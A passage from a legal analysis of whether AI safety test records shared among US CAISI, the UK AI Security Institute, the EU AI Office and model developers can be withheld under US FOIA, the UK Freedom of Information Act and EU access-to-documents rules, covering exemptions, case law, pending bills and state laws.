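Only the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy (for that department's national security programmes) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (for the Coast Guard) may use section 130c. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, may not, so the section does not protect a report that goes straight from London to CAISI. Even the departments that can use the law may not have used it much. ProPublica's *10 USC 130c*, part of a project on FOIA refusals in 2008 and 2009, records 43 claims, all by the Defense Department.

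However, if one of the named officials determines that a foreign government's information is sensitive, passes it to another agency and tells that agency about the determination, the agency must withhold it unless the official authorises release. The National Security Agency belongs to the Defense Department, and its specialists helped US AISI to interpret the o1 results. If AISI sent its report to the National Security Agency, and the Defense Department made the determination before forwarding the report to CAISI, CAISI would have to withhold it. The Secretary of Defense would have to regard the information as of concern to the department, which seems easy for a test of hacking or weapons abilities and harder for a test of persuasion.

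This protection ends on the date the foreign government names. If that government named no date, officials must ask it after ten years whether it wants an extension. The foreign government must also be withholding the information itself. If British officials released the report under the UK Act, American officials would lose this basis for withholding it.

### What the cyber threat law covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies to the Commerce Department. Congress passed it so that companies would tell the government about attacks and security flaws without worrying about lawsuits or publicity. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, agencies must withhold "without discretion" the information companies share under the Act, and sharing it does not waive trade-secret protection. State and local records laws cannot compel its disclosure either.

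The Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is, roughly, technical information needed to identify an attack or a security flaw, and a defensive measure is a technique for detecting or stopping one. If a model under test finds an unknown flaw in a widely used web server and the developer reports it to the government, the description of the flaw is the kind of information the Act protects. The Act does not cover a test score, because knowing that a model solved 45% of a set of challenges does not help anyone identify an attack or a flaw.

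Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards are a borderline case. A developer could describe such a prompt as a method of defeating a security control. That description fits reasonably well if the prompt makes the model leak another customer's data, but it fits poorly if the prompt only gets the model to explain some virology, because no computer system has been compromised.

The Act does not protect AISI's report, even the pages about software flaws. It protects what a "non-Federal entity" shares, and the definition in the U.S. Code (2023) excludes foreign powers, a term that includes foreign governments. A description of a flaw would therefore be secret by law if OpenAI sent it to Commerce under the Act, but not if AISI sent the same description.

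The Act is in force, but only until 11 December 2026, according to Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and revived it several times. In November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI now finds and exploits flaws so quickly that defenders need legal certainty to share information fast. The House version of the annual defence bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version does not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants a free-speech provision attached to any long extension, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

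If the Act lapsed, it would still protect information that companies shared while it was in force. Sharing during a gap would be riskier, because a developer would be relying on Congress to make the next renewal retroactive.

### Candid exchanges with foreign colleagues

Exemption 5 covers "inter-agency or intra-agency memorandums or letters" that an opponent could not obtain from the agency in a lawsuit. These include legal advice and deliberative material, meaning the opinions, recommendations and drafts that officials exchange before a decision. The exemption is meant to let officials speak frankly. If a CAISI analyst writes to a colleague that a draft report understates the danger, CAISI can probably withhold the message.

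Raw scores are mostly facts, so they usually fall outside the deliberative part of the exemption. Unfinished analysis is more likely to be protected. In 2021 the Supreme Court let two wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions about a proposed rule, even though the agencies never issued later opinions on that version of the rule. A draft evaluation that CAISI abandoned after the developer changed the model would be in a similar position.

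All of this assumes that the correspondence stays inside the US government. *Lucaj v. FBI* is the leading case on correspondence that leaves it. The FBI had investigated Doda Lucaj, whom it suspected of aiding attacks meant to influence elections in Montenegro. Lucaj requested records about his arrest and interrogation in Austria. The government withheld two requests for assistance that the Justice Department had sent, one to Austria and the other to a country it would not name.

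The government argued that the letters were in effect internal because it had a common interest with the two countries in the investigation. The trial judge agreed, according to the Justice Department's summary of the ruling, *Lucaj v. FBI* (2016). The Sixth Circuit reversed a year later in *Lucaj v. FBI*, an opinion by Judge Moore (2017). The court held that both the sender and the recipient must be authorities of the US government, according to the Justice Department's *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017).

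Because AISI is not a US agency, its report can count as information "obtained from a person" under Exemption 4, but its emails with CAISI are not the inter-agency letters that Exemption 5 protects. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, if a CAISI analyst emailed the same blunt comment about a developer to the National Security Agency and to AISI, CAISI could use Exemption 5 to withhold the first email but not the second.

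The ruling binds federal courts only in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and a requester can always sue in Washington instead. Courts there have sometimes treated an outside consultant's advice as internal, provided the agency asked for it and the consultant had no stake of its own. CAISI could argue that AISI acted as its consultant on a joint test, but this would probably fail. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat Native American tribes as the Interior Department's consultants because they had written to the department in their own interest. AISI answers to British ministers and tests models for British purposes, so it resembles the tribes more than a hired consultant.

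Notes that CAISI staff write to each other about AISI's findings are still internal, so Exemption 5 can cover the opinions in them. The records exposed to disclosure are those that CAISI and AISI send each other, including comments on drafts, disagreements over what a transcript shows, and speculation about whether a developer has been open with its testers. Joint testing produces many of these records. If they contain no business information and are not classified, CAISI may have no good ground for withholding them.

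### Whether sharing abroad waives protection at home

When CAISI instead writes a report and sends it to the UK government, a requester might argue that CAISI gave up any claim to secrecy by sharing it.

That argument should usually fail. An agency generally loses an exemption when it has officially made the same information public, and giving an ally a copy in confidence does not make it public. The United States routinely shares classified material with allies, and the material remains classified. Under Exemption 4, the main issue is how the owner treats the information. A developer that let one partner government see its documents under a confidentiality agreement can still say that it keeps them private. That claim would be harder to support if ten governments had copies and none had agreed to keep them confidential.

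Exemption 5 is the weakest protection here. The copy that CAISI sent abroad is not an inter-agency record under the reasoning in Lucaj, so a requester can ask for that copy. The requester could also argue that sending it abroad waived any privilege in the original.

Congress has occasionally specified that sharing information does not by itself make it available under FOIA. Section 130d of the U.S. Code does this for confidential business information and sensitive homeland security information that the Defense Department shares with state and local officials under a 2002 law. CAISI's lawyers could argue that this provision codifies the normal rule. A requester's lawyers could reply that Congress would not have needed the provision if sharing never weakened protection from disclosure, and that it does not cover sharing with foreign governments.

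Publication by the partner is more serious than sharing. If AISI releases a developer's documents, the developer can no longer claim that they are private, so Exemption 4 no longer protects the US government's copies. Exemption 1 can still apply, because courts generally look for an official disclosure by the US government. CAISI could therefore, in principle, keep withholding a classified copy of a report that AISI has published online.

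### Bills written for AI testing

Members of Congress have tried to replace this patchwork with secrecy rules written for CAISI. The clearest example is in the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would establish CAISI in statute at NIST under a new name. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would exempt from FOIA any information that a "covered entity" gives the director for the centre's work. The director could not publish the information without the entity's consent, and no American government body could use it to regulate the entity.

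For a developer's own documents, this clause offers much stronger protection than Exemption 4. The developer would not have to show that it had kept a document private, that the document is commercial, or that disclosure would do harm. The clause meets the requirement Congress added in 2009 because it cites Exemption 3 by its section number.

The exemption applies to information that an entity "shared with or provided to" the director, so it does not cover scores that the centre's own staff work out. The text separately allows the director to publish the centre's evaluations when the director thinks it appropriate. A secrecy statute has to do more than leave the matter to an official's judgement, and this provision sets no criteria for withholding and does not mention FOIA. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it lets the centre withhold scores because permission to publish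 implies permission to refuse. The centre would face the same problem with its scores as the Veterans Administration did with its hearing-aid data.

The bill would leave the status of transcripts as unclear as it is under Exemption 4. The bill exempts "any information" a covered entity provides, so a developer could plausibly claim that the exemption covers every answer its model sent from its servers. The drafters could remove the doubt by mentioning test outputs.

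Whether a report from AISI is exempt depends on the bill's loose definition of a covered entity as one "with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" the AI systems in question. AISI can evaluate them, and the definition does not require the entity to be private or American, so on a literal reading its report would be exempt. But the bill has a separate provision for foreign centres or institutes "similar to the Center", and a judge might infer that the drafters did not think of them as covered entities. Oddly, the literal reading would also let AISI publish its findings about an American company's model without asking the company, because the right to consent to publication belongs to whoever provided the information.

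The provision on foreign institutes lets the director share information with them unless they are in a foreign adversary country, and it does not require the recipient to promise secrecy or the developer to agree. The ban on making information public probably does not prevent this, because sharing documents in confidence with a British agency does not make them public. But an American exemption does not bind British officials, so developer documents that are secret by statute at NIST would be subject to the UK Act once AISI held them. Requiring partners to protect what they receive would help, although it could not override their own records laws.

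The whole section would expire five years after enactment. Unlike the 2015 cyber law, it has no clause that keeps protecting information already in the centre's files. A developer that handed over design documents in the fourth year might have to rely on Exemption 4 again a year later.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the bill. According to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, the latest listed cosponsor joined on 14 July 2026, and the bill was still in committee with no recorded votes.

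The other three proposals make different trade-offs. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, would exempt from FOIA any content that a private contributor deems confidential, and only the contributor and the centre could see it. The centre could share aggregated information that does not identify the source. This would protect developers very well, but it would stop the centre from showing a developer's confidential documents to AISI, or even to the National Security Agency. AISI's reports would get no protection because AISI is not a private contributor. Senator Todd Young and three colleagues from both parties introduced the bill on 26 February 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

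By contrast, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516), a U.S. House bill, has no FOIA exemption in its section on CAISI, so public access would still depend on existing law. The section would stop governments from using what a company shares to regulate that company. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill with Obernolte on 27 April 2026, and it went to the House Science Committee and six other committees.

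Obernolte then included an exemption in a larger proposal with Representative Lori Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft dated 2 June, with no bill number. Its secrecy clause is almost the same as the one in H.R. 9363 but would last only three years. The draft defines a covered entity as a private or nonprofit body or a consortium, which seems to exclude a government institute acting alone. A report from AISI might therefore be exempt under H.R. 9363 but not under the draft.

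The draft would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive the safety reports that developers send to CAISI. Each attorney general who opted in would hold another copy, in an office covered by that state's public-records law. It is unclear whether the secrecy clause would cover those copies, because it refers to information provided for CAISI's listed duties and the draft puts safety reports in a different section.

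### State laws and the right to redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish information about catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will do the same from 1 January 2027. SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and the risk assessments of internal model use that developers send to the state from California's public-records law. New York's general records law already lets agencies withhold company information if its release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. That law also covers information "derived from" what a company supplied, so New York officials could probably protect their own analysis more easily than CAISI can.

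These exemptions matter less if developers publish the important facts themselves. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The draft Great American AI Act has a similar rule and would bring state laws on AI model development under federal control.

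Hattingh (2025) argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that such redaction rights could defeat the purpose of bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, none of which had become law at the time. Almost anything valuable and secret can qualify as a trade secret, including a testing method or even the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability. A developer might lawfully redact the whole description of a new safety test, because a rival who learned the basic idea could copy it. A developer could also claim a trade secret to hide something embarrassing, expecting that nobody would check. Hattingh proposed barring developers from redacting information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and allowing state attorneys general to challenge redactions.

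Hattingh accepts part of the case for protecting AI companies' secrets. These secrets are worth a great deal, and the law has good reasons to protect them. A company that had to publish every new testing method would be paying for its rivals' safety research as well as its own. The bills also required developers to justify their redactions, and in New York the attorney general or the state's homeland security division could ask for the full text. I think the case for protection is stronger for methods than for results.

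The description of a new test could save a competitor months of work, but the finding that a model helped novices with a pathogen mainly shows the competitor what to look for in its own models.

The US Constitution may make early promises of secrecy hard to reverse. Trade secrets can count as property, which the government may not take without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing Monsanto's pesticide data could be a taking if the company had submitted the data under a promise of confidentiality, but not if no such promise applied. As Hattingh notes, a federal appeals court later found that tobacco companies could expect secrecy for their ingredients even without an explicit promise. A developer could make a similar argument if Congress passed one of these secrecy clauses and later repealed it. The argument would be weaker for clauses that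 expire after three or five years, because the developer would have known from the start that the promise would end.

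## The UK Freedom of Information Act

The journalist's British request goes to the Cabinet Office. Anyone who asks a British public authority for information in writing has a right to know whether the authority holds it and a right to receive it. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000), as amended to July 2026, has about two dozen exemptions from these rights. A few are absolute, so officials who can establish one need not weigh the public interest. Most are not. These are the likeliest to cover parts of a report that AISI holds:

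| Section | What officials must show | Public-interest test |
|---|---|---|
| 41, confidences | Someone else supplied the information, and somebody could successfully sue over its release | No, but the law of confidence has its own |
| 43(1), trade secrets | The information is a trade secret | Yes |
| 43(2), commercial harm | Release would harm somebody's commercial interests, or would be likely to | Yes |
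| 27(1), international relations | Release would harm Britain's foreign relations or its interests abroad, or would be likely to | Yes |
| 27(2), foreign confidences | Another state or an international body supplied the information in confidence | Yes |
| 23, security bodies | A listed body such as MI5 supplied the information, or the information relates to one | No |
| 24, national security | Safeguarding national security requires secrecy | Yes |
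| 22A, unfinished research | Research is continuing towards a published report, and early release would do harm, or would be likely to | Yes |
| 36, conduct of public affairs | A minister reasonably believes that release would inhibit frank discussion or otherwise harm public business, or would be likely to | Yes |

Under *Section 27*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), harm is "likely" if there is a real and significant risk of it, even if the probability is below 50%. Sections 41 and 27(2) apply only to information that someone else supplied, so officials need a different exemption to withhold AISI's own scores.

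### Information the developer supplied

Section 41 is the best protection for a developer's own documents because it is an absolute exemption. In a decision about a procurement contract, the ICO listed four conditions for using it. The authority must have obtained the information from another person, which can be a company. Releasing it must be a breach of confidence, and someone must be able to sue over the breach and be likely to win.

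A developer can usually show that AISI owed it a duty of confidence, even without a written agreement. In a 1969 case that tribunals still use, the judge asked whether a reasonable recipient would have realised that the supplier was speaking in confidence. A recipient who gets commercially valuable information for a shared business purpose will find it hard to deny this. AISI is in much the same position when a developer explains its safeguards so that the two can look for weaknesses. ICO's *Section 41* warns that a "confidential" label is not enough by itself.

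Although the protection is absolute, the duty of confidence behind it can give way to the public interest, according to the official explanatory notes to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000). This test is harder for a requester to meet than the Act's ordinary one, because it starts from the assumption that people should keep confidences. The public interest defence first covered disclosures that helped to prevent crime, and courts later extended it to other wrongdoing. A document showing that a developer knew its safeguards had failed and launched anyway would therefore be easier to obtain than one explaining how the safeguards work.

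### Agreed documents and the Ryanair fax

The requirement that the information came from someone else has caused the most argument. In January 2005 a *Belfast Telegraph* journalist asked Derry City Council how much Ryanair paid to use the council's airport. The terms were in a 1999 fax from Ryanair headed "private and confidential". The council refused to release them, relying partly on section 41.

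The council lost *Derry City Council v The Information Commissioner*. Ryan, Thomson and Shaw (2006) held that a concluded contract is not information that one side obtains from the other, because it records what both have agreed. They treated the fax as a contract because the two sides had done business on its terms. They recognised that their reasoning could expose an entire contract to disclosure, however strict its confidentiality clauses, unless another exemption applied.

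A testing agreement between AISI and a developer would be in the same position, and a summary of results whose wording the two had negotiated probably would be too. But the tribunal thought technical information attached to a contract might still count as obtained from the company, or as a trade secret. It also left open whether section 41 can cover the positions each side took while bargaining. AISI cannot solve the problem by promising more secrecy, because public authorities may not "contract out" of the Act, as the law firm publication CMS Law-Now's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2004) explained.

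Later rulings have limited the Derry principle. Thanet District Council banned live-animal exports from the port of Ramsgate after more than 40 sheep died in an incident there in 2012. The High Court found the ban unlawful, and the council settled with five exporters but would not name them. A tribunal ordered it to do so because the names were part of the agreed settlements. In the Upper Tribunal, Judge Wikeley overturned this order in *Information Commissioner v Driver and Thanet District Council* (2020) because the exporters had told the council who they were when they claimed compensation. It made no difference that the council later wrote their names into a contract.

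Wikeley relied on a 2014 Court of Appeal ruling about a journalist, Browning, who wanted to know which companies had applied for licences to sell military equipment to Iran. Browning argued that the department had created its own record of the names. The court called it "fanciful" to suggest that companies could lose their confidentiality because of how officials processed the information.

Under these rulings, section 41 can cover a paragraph that AISI wrote if the facts came from the developer's documents. It could also cover the fact that a developer has submitted an unreleased model. It does not cover AISI's scores, because AISI produced them by running the tests. It also would not cover a letter from AISI telling the developer about weaknesses that AISI's staff found. In 2012, the ICO rejected a section 41 claim for a department's letter to the Law Society because the letter contained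 nothing obtained from anyone else.

Transcripts are as hard to classify in the UK as in the United States. The developer could argue that under British law the test is where information came from, and that the answers came from its model. But the company may not have known the answers before AISI did, and the rulings on faxes and exporters' names don't settle the question.

### Grounds for withholding AISI's own scores

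Section 43(2), which covers commercial harm, is the obvious exemption for a score. It applies whoever produced the information, so British officials can use it for the government's own test results, as the Veterans Administration could not in the hearing-aid case. Officials must identify how release would damage somebody's commercial interests and then ask whether the damage is "real, actual, or of substance", wording the Information Rights Tribunal has repeated. A poor security score for a model about to launch should meet this test, because rivals could show it to customers, but the same score probably would not if the developer had since withdrawn the model.

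Even after that stage, the public-interest test can require release, and this applies to trade secrets too. In the Derry case the tribunal accepted that releasing the figures was likely to harm commercial interests, but ordered release because the public interest in disclosure was at least as strong. The airport had never made a profit and depended on public money, and the Commissioner argued that people needed the figures to judge whether the deal was unlawful state aid. Ryanair was not a party to the appeal, and the tribunal's final weighing mentioned only the council's interests. A developer that wants AISI to rely on section 43 should therefore give it evidence of harm.

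Section 24 fits findings about dangerous capabilities better because officials must show that national security requires secrecy, rather than that the findings are commercial. A cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can certify this, and the certificate is conclusive unless someone successfully appeals against it. It can describe the information in general terms and cover documents that do not exist yet, so one certificate could in principle cover a whole series of weapons-related AI tests. Even with a certificate, officials must still weigh the public interest.

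Unlike FOIA, the UK Act does not exempt records just because they are classified. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed that institutes classify or mark early findings of dangerous capabilities before exchanging them. In Britain, a "secret" marking is useful evidence that release would be harmful, but officials still have to justify withholding the record under section 24 or another exemption.

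Section 23 is stronger and narrower than section 24. It covers any information that a listed security body supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to such a body. The list includes MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. If GCHQ wrote some of AISI's hacking challenges, officials could withhold them without showing that release would cause harm. AISI is not on the list, so its own work is covered only where it relates to a listed body.

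AISI might also argue that developers would stop volunteering their models if it had to publish the results. An American court told the Federal Reserve to take a similar argument to Congress, but the UK Act already provides for it in Section 36. That section covers information whose release would, in the reasonable opinion of a "qualified person", harm "the effective conduct of public affairs". For the Cabinet Office, that person is a minister, so a civil servant at AISI cannot make the decision alone.

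A minister's opinion counts for less if the information is statistical, because the Act then drops the reference to a qualified person's opinion. Officials must show that release would have the harmful effect, or would be likely to. Section 36 does not define statistical information. A success rate calculated over hundreds of attempts seems likely to qualify, unlike an analyst's frank comments on it.

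Section 22A protects unfinished research, and AISI is partly a research body. The research programme must be continuing with a view to a published report, though the report need not include the requested information. AISI could therefore withhold transcripts while it prepares a paper that gives only averages, but it must also show that early release would harm, or would be likely to harm, the programme, an individual participant or AISI's own interests. The exemption does not cover a private pre-release test that nobody intends to report publicly, and it stops applying once the research is finished.

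For the page with the prompt that beat the safeguards, officials would probably look elsewhere. Section 31 covers information whose release would make crime harder to prevent, and section 38 covers information that would endanger someone's health or safety. Both require the public-interest test, but it is difficult to see what the public would gain from a working prompt. (Section 40 covers personal data, such as the names of the testers.)

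### A report received from the United States

If CAISI tests a model and sends AISI the results, they may fall under section 27(2), which exempts confidential information from another state, including the organs of its government. Information is confidential for as long as the terms on which Britain received it require secrecy, or the circumstances make it reasonable for the other state to expect secrecy. Officials do not have to show that release would damage relations. As with the American law on sensitive foreign information, a covering letter from CAISI requiring confidentiality could be most of what AISI needs to claim the exemption.

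Without a letter, officials consider how sensitive the information is, how it reached them and the sender's own attitudes to secrecy. If they are unsure, they should ask the sender. In 2008, for example, a tribunal considered a request by the Campaign Against Arms Trade for memoranda of understanding between Britain and Saudi Arabia. According to the ICO, the tribunal refused to impose British ideas about transparency on the Saudi government, which would reasonably have expected secrecy.

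By that reasoning, if the US FOIA would force CAISI to release its own scores, a requester could argue that CAISI had no reasonable expectation that Britain would keep them confidential. The argument would fail if CAISI had shared the scores on an express condition of confidence, because that condition is enough on its own to make them confidential.

Information that is already public is unlikely to be confidential, but officials should check whether the unpublished version contains more detail. For example, if a developer's launch document gives only a single headline score, CAISI's transcripts may still be confidential. A claim of confidentiality can also weaken with age, and the ICO advises officials to consult the supplier again if a long time has passed.

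An authority may still have to release a confidential report if the public-interest test favours disclosure. Arguments for release include public safety and the value of understanding how government protects people. An argument against is that foreign governments may stop sending information if Britain does not keep it secret. The ICO does not count the benefit of informing people in another country, because the Act exists to make British authorities accountable. A requester could therefore cite the British public's need to know about a dangerous model, but not American voters' need.

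In practice, departments give great weight to the supplier's objection. Under an undated official working assumption, *Confidential information obtained from a foreign government or international organisation*, departments should withhold such information if the supplier objects or if they can reasonably assume that it would. The Commissioner has often agreed with the resulting decisions. In ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2017), a requester asked for the department's correspondence with the US State Department about a document called "The Abu Nidal Handbook". The department released some of it and withheld the rest under sections 27(2) and 23, and the Commissioner upheld the refusal.

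Another requester asked the Foreign Office for reports from the World Health Organization, and then for the organisation's request that Britain keep them confidential. The department refused to release either, and the Commissioner found the withheld information exempt, according to *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2022). Of these decisions, this is probably the closest to an exchange of AI results, because it involved an international partner's reports on public health.

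In AISI's own documents about CAISI's results, section 27(2) can cover passages that repeat what CAISI said in confidence, but not AISI's views about it. To withhold those views, officials could use section 27(1) and show that release would harm, or would be likely to harm, relations with the United States. In the Saudi case, the tribunal thought it enough that release would make relations more difficult or require a diplomatic response to limit the damage. A commercial loss to an American developer would not usually count, because the section protects Britain's interests rather than a company's.

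Officials can also argue that a release would worry countries that had no part in the document. In *Edward Williams v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, a tribunal case about a confidential briefing on China for the prime minister, the Commissioner accepted that disclosure might raise doubts about Britain as a trusted partner. AISI could make the same argument about the other members of its international network.

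An email exchange between AISI and CAISI may be better protected from disclosure under UK law than under US law. Under the reasoning in the Lucaj case, CAISI cannot withhold such emails as internal communications under Exemption 5. AISI can use section 27(2) for the messages it received in confidence, and section 27(1) or 36 for its replies.

### Adding the exemptions together

In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to two, that when several exemptions apply to the same information, officials must add together the public interest in maintaining each one, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court backs cumulative approach under freedom of information regime*. Until then, it was unclear what should happen if none of the exemptions was strong enough to justify secrecy alone. 5 Essex Chambers' *A Weighty Issue* (2025) recounts that the case began in 2017, when the journalist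 Brendan Montague asked for information about working groups on trade after Brexit, and the department he asked relied on the international relations exemption among others.

This ruling helps AISI considerably. Releasing a score from a joint test might do modest commercial harm, slightly complicate relations with the United States and make a continuing study harder to finish. Under the approach that the Commissioner defended, each harm alone would have had to outweigh the case for disclosure. Officials can now weigh the harms together, though they should not count the same one twice under different names. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said in its *Statement on Court of Appeal judgment on Freedom of Information Act appeal* (2023), a page it has since updated, that it was considering how to apply the ruling in its casework and guidance.

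### From the request to the ministerial veto

The Cabinet Office must answer promptly, and within 20 working days at most. It can take a further "reasonable" period to weigh the public interest, but it must still send a notice within the original limit that names the exemption and estimates when it will decide. It can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, which might include a request for every transcript from a large test. It can sometimes refuse even to confirm that it holds a report, which matters to a developer if confirming that a test exists would reveal an unannounced model.

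A dissatisfied requester normally asks the department for an internal review first, because the Commissioner can decline a complaint from someone who skipped this step. The Commissioner can require the department to provide information about the case, and then issues a decision that may order release. Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, and then on points of law to the Upper Tribunal and the courts. The department does not have to release anything while an appeal is pending.

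This process can take far longer than the commercial life of an AI model. The Supreme Court ruled on Montague's case eight years after his request. The Thanet request dated from April 2016, and the Upper Tribunal sent the case back for another hearing in November 2020. The delay does not automatically weaken the case for secrecy, because the Derry tribunal assessed the commercial harm as it stood when the council refused the request, not when the appeal was heard. A journalist who wants an old score may therefore do better to make a new request than to keep appealing the refusal of the first one.

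The government can still veto an order to release information. Within 20 working days of the Commissioner's decision, or of the end of an appeal, a cabinet minister or senior law officer can sign a certificate stating that there were reasonable grounds for withholding the information. The order then has no effect, and the minister must lay the certificate before Parliament. The courts can review the veto. In 2014 the Court of Appeal quashed the Attorney General's veto on releasing letters from Prince Charles to ministers, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2015.

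### What a developer can do

The developer cannot veto disclosure, and the code of practice on consulting it is only guidance. The developer also cannot appeal against the Commissioner's decision. It can ask the tribunal to join it to an appeal by the requester or the department, but there may be no such appeal if the department accepts an order to release the score.

A developer should also press the department to claim every relevant exemption early. In the Thanet case, the council tried to add exemptions for legal privilege and commercial harm just over two weeks before the tribunal hearing. The tribunal refused, and Wikeley upheld that part of its decision, even though the exporters had the most to lose.

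The developer's remaining option is to seek judicial review in the High Court, arguing that the department misunderstood an exemption or failed to consider something important. It would have to act quickly, since a court cannot make published information secret again. The Act's exemptions generally allow officials to withhold information but do not forbid them to release it, so the developer would still have to show that the decision to release it was unlawful.

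The developer could also sue for breach of confidence, or seek an injunction before the release. This should work better for its own documents than for AISI's scores. If releasing a design document would be an actionable breach of confidence, section 41 exempts it, so the department could not argue in its defence that the Act required the release. If no exemption protects a score, the Act does require release, and AISI's earlier promise of secrecy would probably not help the developer. All of these remedies depend on the developer hearing about the request in time, so a promise of notice in the testing agreement matters as much in the UK as in the United States.

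### ARIA and the option of excluding AISI

Parliament has already excluded one government-funded technology body from the Act, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and had an initial budget of £800 million. Very few bodies have such an exclusion, and others include MI5 and the Queen, according to *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) by mySociety, a British civic technology charity.

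The Campaign for Freedom of Information objected to excluding a new research agency from the Act, arguing that the Act already protects commercial secrets and research, according to Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law*. The sponsoring department then tried to withhold the evidence behind the exclusion. The Commissioner ruled that it could not, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022). openDemocracy, which had requested the papers, described them in *Revealed* (2022), in which experts called the government's case weak.

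ARIA's exclusion is also incomplete. The agency still answers requests under separate rules on environmental information. In the ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026), a requester who asked about ARIA's climate-cooling programme had received copies of the project proposals, and the Commissioner found that ARIA held nothing more. Because the exclusion applies to ARIA and not to its information, anything it sends to a government department can become subject to the Act there.

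AISI is in a different position because it is part of a government department, and the Act covers departments. But the Act lets ministers limit an authority's entry in the list of covered bodies to information "of a specified description", which on its face would allow an order excluding AISI's testing records. Parliament could instead forbid AISI to disclose what developers give it. Section 44 would then make that information absolutely exempt, much as Exemption 3 does in the United States.

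The most far-reaching change would be to add AISI to the list of security bodies in section 23, which Parliament has extended several times, most recently in 2024. Every British public authority could then withhold information that came from AISI or related to it, without applying a public-interest test. Even ARIA's exclusion from the Act does not give other authorities that power.

The campaigners' objection to the ARIA exclusion applies to AISI too, because the existing exemptions can already cover design documents, dangerous prompts, foreign reports and many scores. But a developer cannot be certain before a test that this material will be withheld. For most of it, someone will weigh the public interest only after a request arrives, when the results are known and may be alarming.

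## EU access-to-documents rules and the AI Act's confidentiality article

The journalist's third request goes to the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) gives people a right to the Commission's documents, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect companies' secrets. Article 78 does not mention the older law, so officials and judges will have to decide how the two laws apply together.

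### Who can ask, and for what

Companies registered in a member state have the same right to request documents as EU citizens and residents, so an American competitor could apply through an Irish subsidiary. Applicants do not have to give a reason.

The right covers any document the Commission holds, including those it received from others, so AISI's report, the developer's design documents and the AI Office's own test results can all be requested. It applies regardless of medium, so a text message from an AI Office official to a developer could also count as a document. In May 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled the Commission's refusal to give a journalist text messages between its president and Pfizer's chief executive, because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have them.

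The rules are harder to apply to transcripts stored in a database, because the Commission has to supply documents only in a version that already exists. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the higher court, held that information counts as an existing document if staff can extract it with the database's ordinary search tools, but not if producing it would take substantial work. The journalist could probably get the AI Office to consider releasing the transcript of a particular test, but could not make it write software to work out how often the model refused requests in Polish.

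The Commission has 15 working days to answer an access request and can take another 15 in exceptional cases, such as when someone asks for a very large number of documents. An applicant who gets a refusal can ask it to reconsider, and the same time limits apply. If it does not reply in time, the applicant can treat the silence as a refusal and go to the General Court or to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints but cannot order a release.

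### Exceptions with and without a public-interest test

Article 4 of the regulation requires the Commission to withhold a document if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or an individual's privacy, which EU data-protection law defines further. These exceptions have no public-interest test, so once the Commission has shown that a release would damage security, it must refuse however much the public would learn.

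The other exceptions protect commercial interests, court proceedings and legal advice, the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, and the Commission's own decision-making. The Commission must release a document covered by these exceptions if an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A law-journal article, *Anaemic existence of the overriding public interest in disclosure*, calls the first group of exceptions mandatory and the second discretionary. These labels are a little misleading, since the regulation uses "shall refuse" for both.

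The public security exception would cover the page of AISI's report with the prompt that beat the safeguards, as well as a detailed finding about pathogens. EU law protects these pages more firmly than the UK Act does, because British officials relying on section 24 must still weigh the public interest. If AISI objects to the release, the Commission can also argue that ignoring the objection would damage relations with Britain. The Commission must describe a risk that is reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical, but EU judges give it wide latitude on security and foreign relations and mostly check for obvious errors.

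The commercial exception covers a poor hacking score if its release would harm the developer. Like section 43(2) of the UK Act, it applies no matter who produced the score. The inspections exception is more useful while an investigation is still running. Under the decision-making exception, the Commission can withhold any relevant document whose release would seriously undermine a decision it has not yet made. After the decision, it can use the exception only for opinions written for internal use.

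In principle, a requester can overcome any of these exceptions by showing an overriding public interest, and this occasionally works. In 2014 the General Court accepted that there was such an interest in documents about an air cargo cartel and partly upheld an appeal by the logistics company Schenker, according to Mondaq's *EU General Court partially upholds appeal against Commission decision*. Citing transparency in general is usually not enough, so the journalist would do better to point to something specific, such as evidence that the developer launched the model without making the promised fix.

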